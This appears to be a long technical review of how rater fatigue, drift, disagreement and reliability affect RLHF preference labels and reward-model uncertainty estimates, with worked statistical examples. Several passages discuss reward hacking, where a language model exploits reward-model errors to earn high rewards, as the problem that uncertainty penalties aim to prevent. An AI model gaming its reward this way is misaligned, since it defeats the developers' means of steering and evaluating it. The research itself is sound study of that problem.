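The filter needs about 20 votes to reflect most of the fall. Smoothing is closer to the truth after the fall, but it also lowers the estimates for pairs that the rater judged well. This illustrates Glickman's objection that a random walk with small steps can represent a sudden drop only as a gradual decline. Smoothing still has the smaller error over the whole session, because it uses votes cast both before and after each pair. A filter is the right tool for deciding during a session whether a rater needs a break. When a reward model is trained afterwards, all the votes are available, so there is no reason to ignore the later ones.

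### What a constant reliability does to the labels

A model with a single reliability would set γ to 0.55 for this rater, because the rater chose the better response in 75 percent of all pairs. That value is too low for the first half of the session and too high for the second. An early vote should multiply the odds by 7.4 and a late one by 1.6, but the model uses 3 for both.

The difference can reverse which choice the model favors. Suppose a second rater with a steady γ of 0.75 disagrees with the first about an early pair, when the first rater was still careful. The first rater's choice should have a probability of 62 percent, but the constant model assigns 60 percent to the second rater's choice. If they disagree about a late pair, the second rater's choice should have a probability of 73 percent, but the constant model still assigns it only 60 percent.

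The reward estimates are also biased if many raters tire in the same way and see the pairs in the same order. Votes on the early pairs are then much more decisive, and a model with constant reliabilities can fit this only by giving those pairs wider margins. In this example, it estimates margins four times as wide for the early pairs as for the late ones, when the true margins are equal. Showing each rater the pairs in a different random order prevents this and requires no extra votes.

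### How much raters drift

The most detailed records of individual raters come from image labelling. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, studied CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9 percent. Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had been 94.9 percent accurate throughout, chance would have produced only about one such fall. Harder images do not explain the falls, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

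The individual curves have different shapes. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15 percent accuracy briefly in the middle and recovered completely, while passing nine of ten attention checks. A third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. A random walk can follow all three curves, but a model in which everyone slowly tires would fit only the first, and would fit it poorly.

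Large falls were rare in this dataset, at 0.7 percent of workers, but the task was short and easy, and harder work may be more tiring. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Drift does not always change the decision, however. When Mou and colleagues simulated a system that chooses between a radiologist and a classifier, they had to exaggerate the radiologist's drift because a realistic amount never changed which was the better choice.

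In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for rare cases. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two, most clearly for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as labelling on autopilot.

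Longer runs could also come from a change in the mix of tweets. With the dataset's overall mix of labels, a student who judged every tweet on its merits would have runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. If a late batch were 60 percent neutral, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive, the average for an equally careful student would be 1.85.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. This fits a gradual change in standards, since students working at the same time would be at the same stage of that change. But the long gaps were mostly in the late batches, so anything else that changed between batches could produce the same pattern. The students may also have sometimes worked together, since their agreement was near-perfect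 on a task where the line between negative and neutral is blurred.

In a third study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items appeared again later, and the raters were not told which. One rater gave the same label to 76 percent of the 80 repeats and the other to 84 percent, and few labels changed to or from "annoying".

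The second rater nevertheless called 5.6 percent of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change came between the two labelling days. The hidden repeats could not have detected it, because each repeat fell in the same batch as the original. Measuring drift from week to week requires repeating items across weeks. The rise is weak evidence of drift, since a test for a trend across the rater's whole sequence gave p = 0.07.

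These three studies cover photographs, the sentiment of tweets and reactions to a phrase, not preferences between AI responses. The nearest equivalent for preference datasets is the inconsistent scoring that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. But variation in no particular direction is ordinary noise, and they did not test whether scores moved steadily with time. Drift in preference labels is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

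### When the responses change instead

In preference data, falling agreement is poor evidence of rater drift, because developers often collect labels in rounds. They train a language model on the first round of votes, generate new responses with the improved model and ask for more votes. If the later responses are all good, they differ less in quality, and careful raters will disagree more often.

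Votes on new pairs cannot show whether reliability γ has fallen or the margins Δ have shrunk, because the votes depend only on the product γΔ. If reliability starts at 1 and the margins at 2, the product falls to 0.5 whether reliability drops to 0.25 or the margins shrink to 0.5. When the language model's progress shrinks the margins, a dynamic model that assumed stable margins would attribute the change to less reliable raters. It would then discount votes on the close pairs that the developer most needs to learn from.

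The remedy is to have raters judge a fixed set of comparisons again at intervals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against drift, and a fixed set can serve as both. The responses in the set never change, so a fall in agreement on them must come from the raters. The table shows how often two raters agree in each case.

| What changed | New pairs, early → late | Fixed set, early → late |
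|---|---|---|
| Reliability falls from 1 to 0.25 | 79% → 53% | 79% → 53% |
| Margins shrink from 2 to 0.5 | 79% → 53% | 79% → 79% |
| Reliability falls to 0.5 and margins shrink to 1 | 79% → 53% | 79% → 61% |

The fixed set also puts the two periods on a common scale. In the last row, raters choose the better response in the fixed set 88 percent of the time at first and 73 percent later. The log-odds fall from 2 to 1, so reliability has halved. Dividing the log-odds of the later votes on new pairs by that reliability gives the correct margin of 1.

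The same judgments help to separate fatigue from a change of standards. When raters tire, their choices move towards an even split on every pair in the set. If they have instead come to value brevity, their choices move towards the shorter response on pairs that differ in length, enough to reverse the majority preference on some of them, and stay the same on the other pairs.

A fixed set must be large enough to detect the change. A standard test at the 5 percent level needs roughly 330 judgments at each date to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 88 to 80 percent. Raters should not recognise the pairs, so the project needs to hide them among ordinary work and draw them from a pool large enough that each person rarely sees any given pair. Once newer models write noticeably better responses, raters may still recognise the old ones and treat them differently.

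### When all raters shift together

A rater whose judgment changes alone stands out against the others, but no one stands out if all the raters change in the same way at once. Dangauthier and colleagues attribute the equivalent point about chess to Rod Edwards, who compiled historical ratings. If two equal players learn the same new idea at the same time and play only each other, their results will not show that either has improved. In preference data, the fitted rewards follow the majority, so a shift that all raters share becomes part of the rewards. Each rater's reliability then looks normal, and so does accuracy on held-out votes if those votes come from the same raters in the same condition.

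Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for one such shift. They define a rater's state as current mood, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting values. They hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from preference work on prompts about abuse or suicide, or from other jobs, such as content moderation, that the same companies assign them.

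Their model is simple. Let p₀ be the share of votes for the more comforting response when raters are in their usual state, f the fraction of votes that raters cast in the altered state, and δ the change in that share when they do. The overall share is

p = p₀ + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 percent, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a margin of 0.12 instead of zero. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal solution, an extra margin of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), or 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

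More raters do not remove the shift, because fδ does not depend on their number. Shared conditions also make it harder to detect. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between votes within a group is ρ, the votes contain as much information as

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, that is about 48. The standard error of the share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would disappear in the noise.

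Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose f, δ and ρ to illustrate the mechanism, and the λ of 0.1 is also only an example. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the authors say that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The arithmetic shows that a shared shift would survive averaging, but not that such a shift exists, or that strain would push raters towards comforting responses rather than, for instance, short ones that are quicker to read.

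The proposal is more useful as a list of checks. A developer with timestamps and rater identities can test whether preferences drift within sessions, whether they shift after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same moment. These tests must control for prompt topic, language model version and changes in instructions. If the drift disappears under those controls, the hypothesis loses support. The planned pilot study can show whether the measures of emotional style work, but it cannot trace that style to the raters because it examines only the outputs of three versions of one public language model.

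A dynamic model can include a shared shift directly:

P(rater s prefers A to B at step t) = σ(γ_(s,t)(Δ + u_t x))

Here x is the difference between A and B in some feature, such as warmth, and u_t is the extra weight that all raters give it at step t. Adding a constant to every u_t and subtracting that constant times x from each margin leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The data can therefore show that the weight on warmth rose in June, but not whether the raters judged correctly in May or in July. Judgments of the fixed set by rested raters, or by people who have not done the distressing work, would give the developer a reason to prefer one period.

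New instructions also shift all raters at once, this time deliberately. If a developer tells raters in June to stop rewarding length, the model should follow the votes cast after that change, because the earlier ones reflect an outdated standard. Smoothing u_t across that date would carry the old standard into the new labels, so the model should let u_t jump there. Having raters judge the fixed set once before the change and once after shows which old labels the developer needs to collect again.

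## Which reward-model uncertainties are real and which come from the raters

Raters' slips, disagreement and drift all affect the votes that train a reward model. Some reward models return a measure of uncertainty with each reward. Developers use it to decide which comparisons to label next, which rewards to trust and which data to discard. Developers who do this assume that it measures the model's ignorance about the responses, but careless raters can make it too large or too small, or bias the reward itself.

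### How a reward model reports uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of measuring a reward's uncertainty:

- An ensemble of heads puts 20 small networks on top of one language model, each with different random starting weights.
- An ensemble of adapters trains eight sets of small changes to the language model's own layers.
- Dropout runs one trained model 20 times, each time with a different random part of its final layer switched off.
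- A Bayesian last layer treats the weights θ of the final layer as uncertain and calculates a posterior for them.

The ensembles and dropout produce several rewards for each response. Their average is the reward r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty u. For the Bayesian last layer, let z be the list of features that the language model computes for a response, and let d be the difference between the two lists in a training comparison. Then

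r = θ·z, and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ w d dᵀ + cI

The sum runs over all training comparisons, w is p(1 − p) for the model's predicted probability p, and c comes from the prior. H measures how much evidence the comparisons contain about each direction in the feature space. A response has a small u if raters have often compared responses that differ in the features it has.

Other reward models, such as the one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, predict a variance that represents randomness in how people value a response, not a shortage of data.

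Uncertainty about a reward can be much larger than uncertainty about the margin between two rewards. Suppose three heads give response A rewards of 5, 1 and −3, and response B rewards of 4, 0 and −4. The rewards for each response have a standard deviation of 4, yet every head puts A ahead by exactly 1. The heads differ only by an additive constant, which votes cannot determine. *RewardUQ* limits this problem with a training penalty that pulls each head's rewards towards zero. A developer who needs only the margin can calculate it separately for each head, which removes the constant.

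### What the comparison found

The researchers trained reward models from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. They computed an interval around each response's reward and counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. A ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes.

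The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when that model was already a reward model trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Scores also rose less and less as model size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models.

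These results provide little evidence about careless human raters. The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, which was labeled by an AI model, and none of the four methods uses the rater's identity as input.

### A clear pair that looks close

*RewardUQ* treats all uncertainty about the reward as epistemic because it assumes that each vote is Bernoulli, with probability σ(Δ) of favoring A. Any yes-or-no vote from a randomly chosen rater is Bernoulli, so the assumption is restrictive only because it sets the probability to σ(Δ) for every rater.

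Suppose A is better by a margin of 2. Careful raters choose it 88 percent of the time, but half of the raters guess. A's share of the pooled votes is

0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.69

and the margin that fits this share is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. The model has learned that a clear pair is close. The same mixture of raters compresses other margins as follows:

| True margin | A's share if all raters are careful | A's share if half guess | Fitted margin |
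|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 75% | 1.10 |

A pair's fitted margin cannot exceed 1.10, however clear the preference. Extra votes only narrow the interval around the wrong value. After 1,000 votes on the pair with a true margin of 2, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.67 to 0.94, so the epistemic uncertainty is small even though the estimate is too low.

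Calibration tests on votes from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that 69 percent of new votes will favour A and 69 percent do.

If every comparison had the same mixture of raters, the estimated margins would be in the same order as the true margins. The order can change when the mixture varies. For example, a medical pair with a true margin of 2 gets an estimated margin of 0.80 if half its raters guess, while a poetry pair with a true margin of 1 gets an estimate of 1 if its raters are careful.

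An appendix to *RewardUQ* describes an alternative model with normally distributed rewards. This model can fit a 69 percent share with the correct margin of 2 if each reward has a standard deviation of about 2.6, but it fits equally well with a margin of 0.80 and no randomness in the rewards.

### How much one label reveals

The Fisher information that a label carries about the margin Δ depends on the rater's reliability γ. In the scaled model, the rater prefers A with probability p = σ(γΔ). The label y is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B.

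1. The log-likelihood of the vote is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
2. Its slope with respect to Δ is γ(y − p).
3. The information is the average of the squared slope. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information is γ²p(1 − p).

After n such labels, the standard error of the margin is about 1/√(nγ²p(1 − p)). At a margin of 2, a label from a rater with γ = 1 provides 0.105 units of information and one from a rater with γ = 0.25 provides 0.015, so it takes about seven labels from the less reliable rater to match one from the more reliable one.

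If a model sets every γ to 1, its estimate of the margin Δ is actually an estimate of γΔ, and its standard error is γ times the correct one. The next table shows the average results for 100 labels from raters with γ = 0.25 when the true margin is 2.

| Reliability used in the fit | Estimated margin | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (correct) | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

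The second interval is a quarter as wide as it should be and excludes the true value. With unusually reliable raters, the interval would instead be too wide, by a factor of two at γ = 2.

Both intervals in the table exclude zero by the same number of standard errors, so the mistake does not weaken the evidence about which response is better. Pooling reliable and unreliable raters who judge the same pair does weaken it. If 50 careful raters and 50 guessers vote on a pair with a margin of 2, the estimated margin is 4.6 standard errors above zero in a model that distinguishes the two groups, but only 3.7 in a model that pools them.

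The same correction applies to the Bayesian last layer, where the weight w of each comparison should be γ²p(1 − p). *RewardUQ* leaves out even the p(1 − p), following earlier work, because recalculating it after every new label takes a lot of computation. The reported uncertainty then depends only on which responses the raters compared, so a hundred guesses reduce it as much as a hundred careful judgments on the same comparisons.

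In practice γ is also an estimate. For a pair with 100 labels, a margin of 2 and a γ of 0.5, the standard error of the margin is 0.45 if γ is known exactly. If γ is estimated from other comparisons with a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the margin roughly doubles to 0.92.

### Confidence intervals when raters differ

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, include this extra uncertainty in the intervals of a whole reward model. They use the scaled formula, but instead of giving each person a separate γ, they model reliability as a weighted sum of rater characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They fix one weight in advance to set the scale. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights θ and the reliability weights.

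Let I_θθ be the information about the reward weights, I_γγ the information about the reliability weights, and I_θγ the overlap between them. The information left for the rewards is

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ

The subtracted term is the information that the data cannot attribute to rewards rather than reliability, and subtracting it widens the intervals. If all the labels came from one pair and one group of raters with unknown reliability γ, nothing would be left after the subtraction, because the votes would determine only the product of γ and the reward difference Δ.

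In simulations with votes generated from this model, the 95 percent intervals for four rewards contained the true value 92 to 94 percent of the time with 200 votes and about 95 percent with 600. The simulated rewards had only three features.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, using 2,048 features of each response and 38 of each rater. Estimated reliability was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.079 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

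The intervals around these estimates look too narrow. The one for fluency in English runs from 0.004 to 0.014. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, an interval this narrow would require typical margins of about 4, even if every label in the training set came from a fluent speaker. The two pairs of responses printed in the paper have margins of 0.02 and 1.5. Either the intervals are wrong or the fit has inflated the margins.

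The estimates are also hard to interpret as reliability. As with individual reliabilities, a group with minority tastes gets a low estimate. Two people with the same profile get the same estimate, even if one reads every response and the other reads none.

When comparing two responses, the researchers add the variances of their rewards because different language models wrote the responses. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so much of the error can cancel in the difference. For two film reviews, the method gives a margin of 0.02 with an interval from −1.14 to 1.18. If the errors in the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.39. Across 805 prompts, the method found only six more wins than losses for one language model over another, perhaps partly because the intervals were needlessly wide.

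The intervals helped to choose among responses. The researchers generated 128 responses to each of the 805 prompts and selected the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest reward. A separate reward model scored the selected responses. Selecting by lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, across several selection rules and numbers of candidates. In the simplest version, the improvement was between 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The experiment did not include lower bounds from a model without rater terms, so it does not show whether modelling the raters contributed to the gain.

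### Splitting the uncertainty of a vote

Entropy measures how unpredictable a vote is. It is 1 bit when both choices are equally likely and 0 when the result is certain. Bayesian models commonly split it in two:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is how unpredictable a vote would still be if the rewards were known. Mutual information is how much a vote is expected to reveal about the rewards. It is high when plausible versions of the reward model make confident but opposite predictions, and zero when they all predict the same probability.

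With rater identities, expected entropy splits into a part within raters and a part between them, as the variance of the votes did:

H(vote) = H(vote | rewards, rater) + I(vote; rater | rewards) + I(vote; rewards)

Here H is entropy and I is mutual information. Four situations that all give A a 69 percent chance, and so a total entropy of 0.89 bits, divide it differently:

| Situation | Within a rater | Between raters | About the rewards |
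|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair: margin 0.80, careful raters | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear pair: margin 2, half the raters guess | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Steady split: 69 percent always choose A, the rest always B | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Too little data: careful raters, margin +2 with probability 0.75, otherwise −2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.37 |

A standard reward model can distinguish only the last row because it adds the first two columns together. The split understates how much uncertainty the guessers add to the clear pair. Replacing them with careful raters would remove 0.37 bits, but knowing which raters guess would remove only 0.13 because their votes would stay unpredictable.

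A developer therefore needs to ask what would reduce an uncertainty as well as how large it is.

| Source of uncertainty | What would reduce it | Does it concern the responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels on similar responses | More labels, preferably from reliable raters | Yes |
| Close pair | Nothing, although more labels would show that the pair is close | Yes |
| Steady disagreement | Nothing for an anonymous vote; knowing the rater makes it predictable | Yes, together with the raters' values |
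| Slips and guessing | Better raters | No |
| Unknown reliability | More labels per rater, or gold questions | No |
| Unclear whether a dissent was a slip | Repeat labels | Unknown until the rater repeats the judgment |
| Responses unlike the training data | Labels on responses of that kind | Yes |
| An error that all raters share | An outside check, such as looking up a dose | No, and the votes do not reveal it |

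### Uncertainty that no rater model reaches

During reinforcement learning, the language model may write responses unlike any that people compared. Knowing each rater's reliability does not help with these responses, because no rater has voted on anything similar. In the Bayesian last layer, u for such responses stays close to the value set by the prior, whatever the raters' γ.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features are far from those of responses the language model produced before reinforcement learning. Careless votes do not directly affect this distance, since it depends on the texts and not on the labels. But the penalty also discourages responses that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

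The distance can also be small when the reward model is badly wrong. If its features don't capture whether a painkiller dose is correct, two answers with different doses look nearly identical, and the model assigns the same low uncertainty to both. An ensemble built on one language model has the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gleave and Irving found that ensemble uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's errors. They attributed this partly to the similarity of ensemble members trained from the same language model. This fits the finding in *RewardUQ* that the starting model matters more than the method for measuring uncertainty.

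### Choosing what to label

Developers want to spend their labelling budget on the comparisons they can learn the most from. InfoGain, the rule in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), selects the comparison whose label has the highest mutual information with the reward model's parameters. This avoids a weakness of selecting by total entropy, which would rank all four situations in the entropy table equally and use labels on close pairs and steady splits.

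The selection rule still needs to account for who will answer. In the last situation in that table, a vote from a careful rater provides 0.37 bits, a vote from someone with γ = 0.25 provides 0.03 bits, and a guess provides none. A rule that ignores γ assigns 0.37 bits to all three.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* applies the two-part split to an AI judge that predicts how a pool of experts would vote. A regression estimates how many expert labels each prediction is worth. Suppose the judge predicts that 70 percent of the experts would choose A, and the regression gives this prediction the weight of five labels. If three of five experts then choose A, the estimate becomes (5 × 0.7 + 3)/10, or 65 percent. The amount by which another label reduces expected squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the total evidence. For an evenly split item,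 this reduction is about seven times as large when the total evidence equals 5 labels as when it equals 15.

In a test with known answers, the judge read descriptions of 500 imaginary three-sided dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The bias of a die stood in for disagreement among experts. Estimated epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the error of the combined estimate and 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.12 and 0.45. The judge's own confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it was detailed and the predictions were almost perfect.

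The researchers also used the method to choose which of 3,113 sentence pairs to send for more labels. A hundred people had judged each pair, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second. The researchers revealed up to ten of these labels per pair, sent a tenth of the pairs for another label, and measured how much closer this moved the estimates to the vote shares in a held-out half of the labels.

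| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest total entropy | 8.2 |
| Random | 8.3 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty almost doubled the benefit of the same number of labels, but counting existing labels worked about as well. The regression trusted the judge almost equally on every pair, so the pairs differed mainly in how many labels they had. The planned main comparison used a slightly different score. That score removed 12.7 units, but its advantage over total entropy could have been due to chance. The model also combines slips with real disagreement, which is safe only if the extra labels come from careful experts.

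Selecting by mutual information can fail badly. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained a classifier on Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one of 28 emotion categories. In each of 20 rounds, a rule chose 500 more comments for training. The final accuracy in three runs was:

| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
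|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.297 | 0.084 | 0.201 |
| Total entropy | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Random | 0.456 | 0.453 | 0.454 |

Inoshita and Ueno think that the rule concentrated on rare emotions and, because it scored each comment separately, filled its batches with similar examples. They did not test a version that spreads each batch across different kinds of comments. Preference votes have no rare category, so the collapse may be less severe there, but a batch of near-identical comparisons would still waste labels. Total entropy was also better than mutual information at flagging the classifier's mistakes. This makes sense because a prediction of the majority label can be wrong when people disagree, even if the model has nothing left to learn.

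Results on preference data are modest too. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested uncertainty sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where it lagged behind the paper's own method at first and later caught up.

Selective labelling can also amplify rater bias. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's errors may cancel over an ordinary sample but not over an actively chosen one. Suppose a judge favours long answers to coding questions and short answers to cooking questions. With equal numbers of both, the fitted preference for length is near zero. If the selection rule mostly picks coding questions, the reward model learns to favour long answers to every kind of question. Human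 raters with the same habits would cause the same problem.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers also use uncertainty to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's errors. With an ensemble, they can average the rewards, take the lowest one, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

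effective reward = −λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

E is the average over the plausible rewards, and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. When λ is very large, the formula gives the average, and when λ is close to zero, it gives the lowest reward. If the plausible rewards have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it becomes

μ − σ²/(2λ)

The normal version can be much too cautious. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. With λ = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the normal version gives −4.5, far below even the lowest member's reward. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as a default, because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of the distribution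 even less well.

The penalty for uncertainty comes from seeking protection against the worst plausible rewards, not from uncertainty alone. The researchers also use a Bayesian argument to derive the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain responses.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if σ² tracks real epistemic uncertainty. Suppose λ is 1, a technical answer has a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1.5, and a vaguer answer has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2. The penalty lowers their rewards to 0.5 and 0.8, so the vaguer answer wins. If 1.3 of the technical answer's variance came from raters who did not follow it, the correct penalty would apply only to the remaining 0.2 and leave that answer at 1.8. Training with the uncorrected penalty would teach the language model to avoid topics that raters find tiring.

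Variance can also come from steady disagreement between raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that a model trained to predict a full distribution of rewards more often predicts several peaks when people's repeated ratings of a response are split. Penalising such responses steers the language model towards answers that nobody dislikes. That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but for a question about a gift or a poem it would mostly make the answers bland. More data would not settle whether to apply the penalty, because the developer is choosing how much weight to give to people who object.

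*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards for both ensemble disagreement and variation among raters, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking. The tests used simulated raters in grid worlds and simple robot simulations, not language models. The method assumes that rewards are less accurate where raters disagree more. That assumption would fail if raters all trusted the same wrong dose, because their votes would agree even though the reward was inaccurate.

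### Filtering and weighting the data

A simpler response to disagreement is to train only on comparisons where the raters agreed. But if each of n raters prefers A with probability p, the odds that a unanimous panel chose A are (p/(1 − p))ⁿ, so keeping only unanimous panels multiplies the fitted margin by n.

With four raters, the filter raises a close pair's margin from 0.4 to 1.6. The clear pair from the pooling example has a true margin of 2, which guessing reduces to 0.80 and the filter then raises to 3.2. Filtering removes some careless votes, but it makes the model overconfident on the close pairs that remain.

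In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use estimated reliabilities instead. They fit Dawid and Skene's model with three possible true labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. They drop the comparisons whose most probable label is a tie. They weight each remaining comparison based on how strongly the raters agree, giving more reliable raters more influence. If four raters are equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50.

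The researchers applied this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against an older GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for response length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 30.3 percent before this training.

| Method | MultiPref, majority labels → reliability-aware | HelpSteer2, majority labels → reliability-aware |
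|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 28.8% → 31.8% |
| SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 28.6% → 40.3% |
| IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 38.7% → 38.8% |

Most results also improved on a second language model and a harder benchmark, although a few fell by about a point or less. Most of the DPO gain came from the estimated labels. Using the agreement weights with majority labels gave a win rate of 35.8 percent on MultiPref, almost the same as ordinary DPO. Using the estimated labels without the weights gave 37.5 percent.

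The new labels raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 percent, so about a fifth fewer comparisons remained to train the reliability-aware model. To check whether filtering alone could explain the gain, Huang and colleagues removed comparisons on which raters had reported low confidence. That raised the win rate to only 36.1 percent. But a rater can be confident and still disagree with everyone else, so a fairer test would remove the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the most divided votes.

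It is also unclear how much the estimated reliabilities reflect raters' care. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. In MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest scores had labelled very few comparisons, and a cautious prior like BBQ's is meant to prevent such low scores based on little data. An overall win rate could also rise if the method removed careful minorities' preferences along with careless votes.
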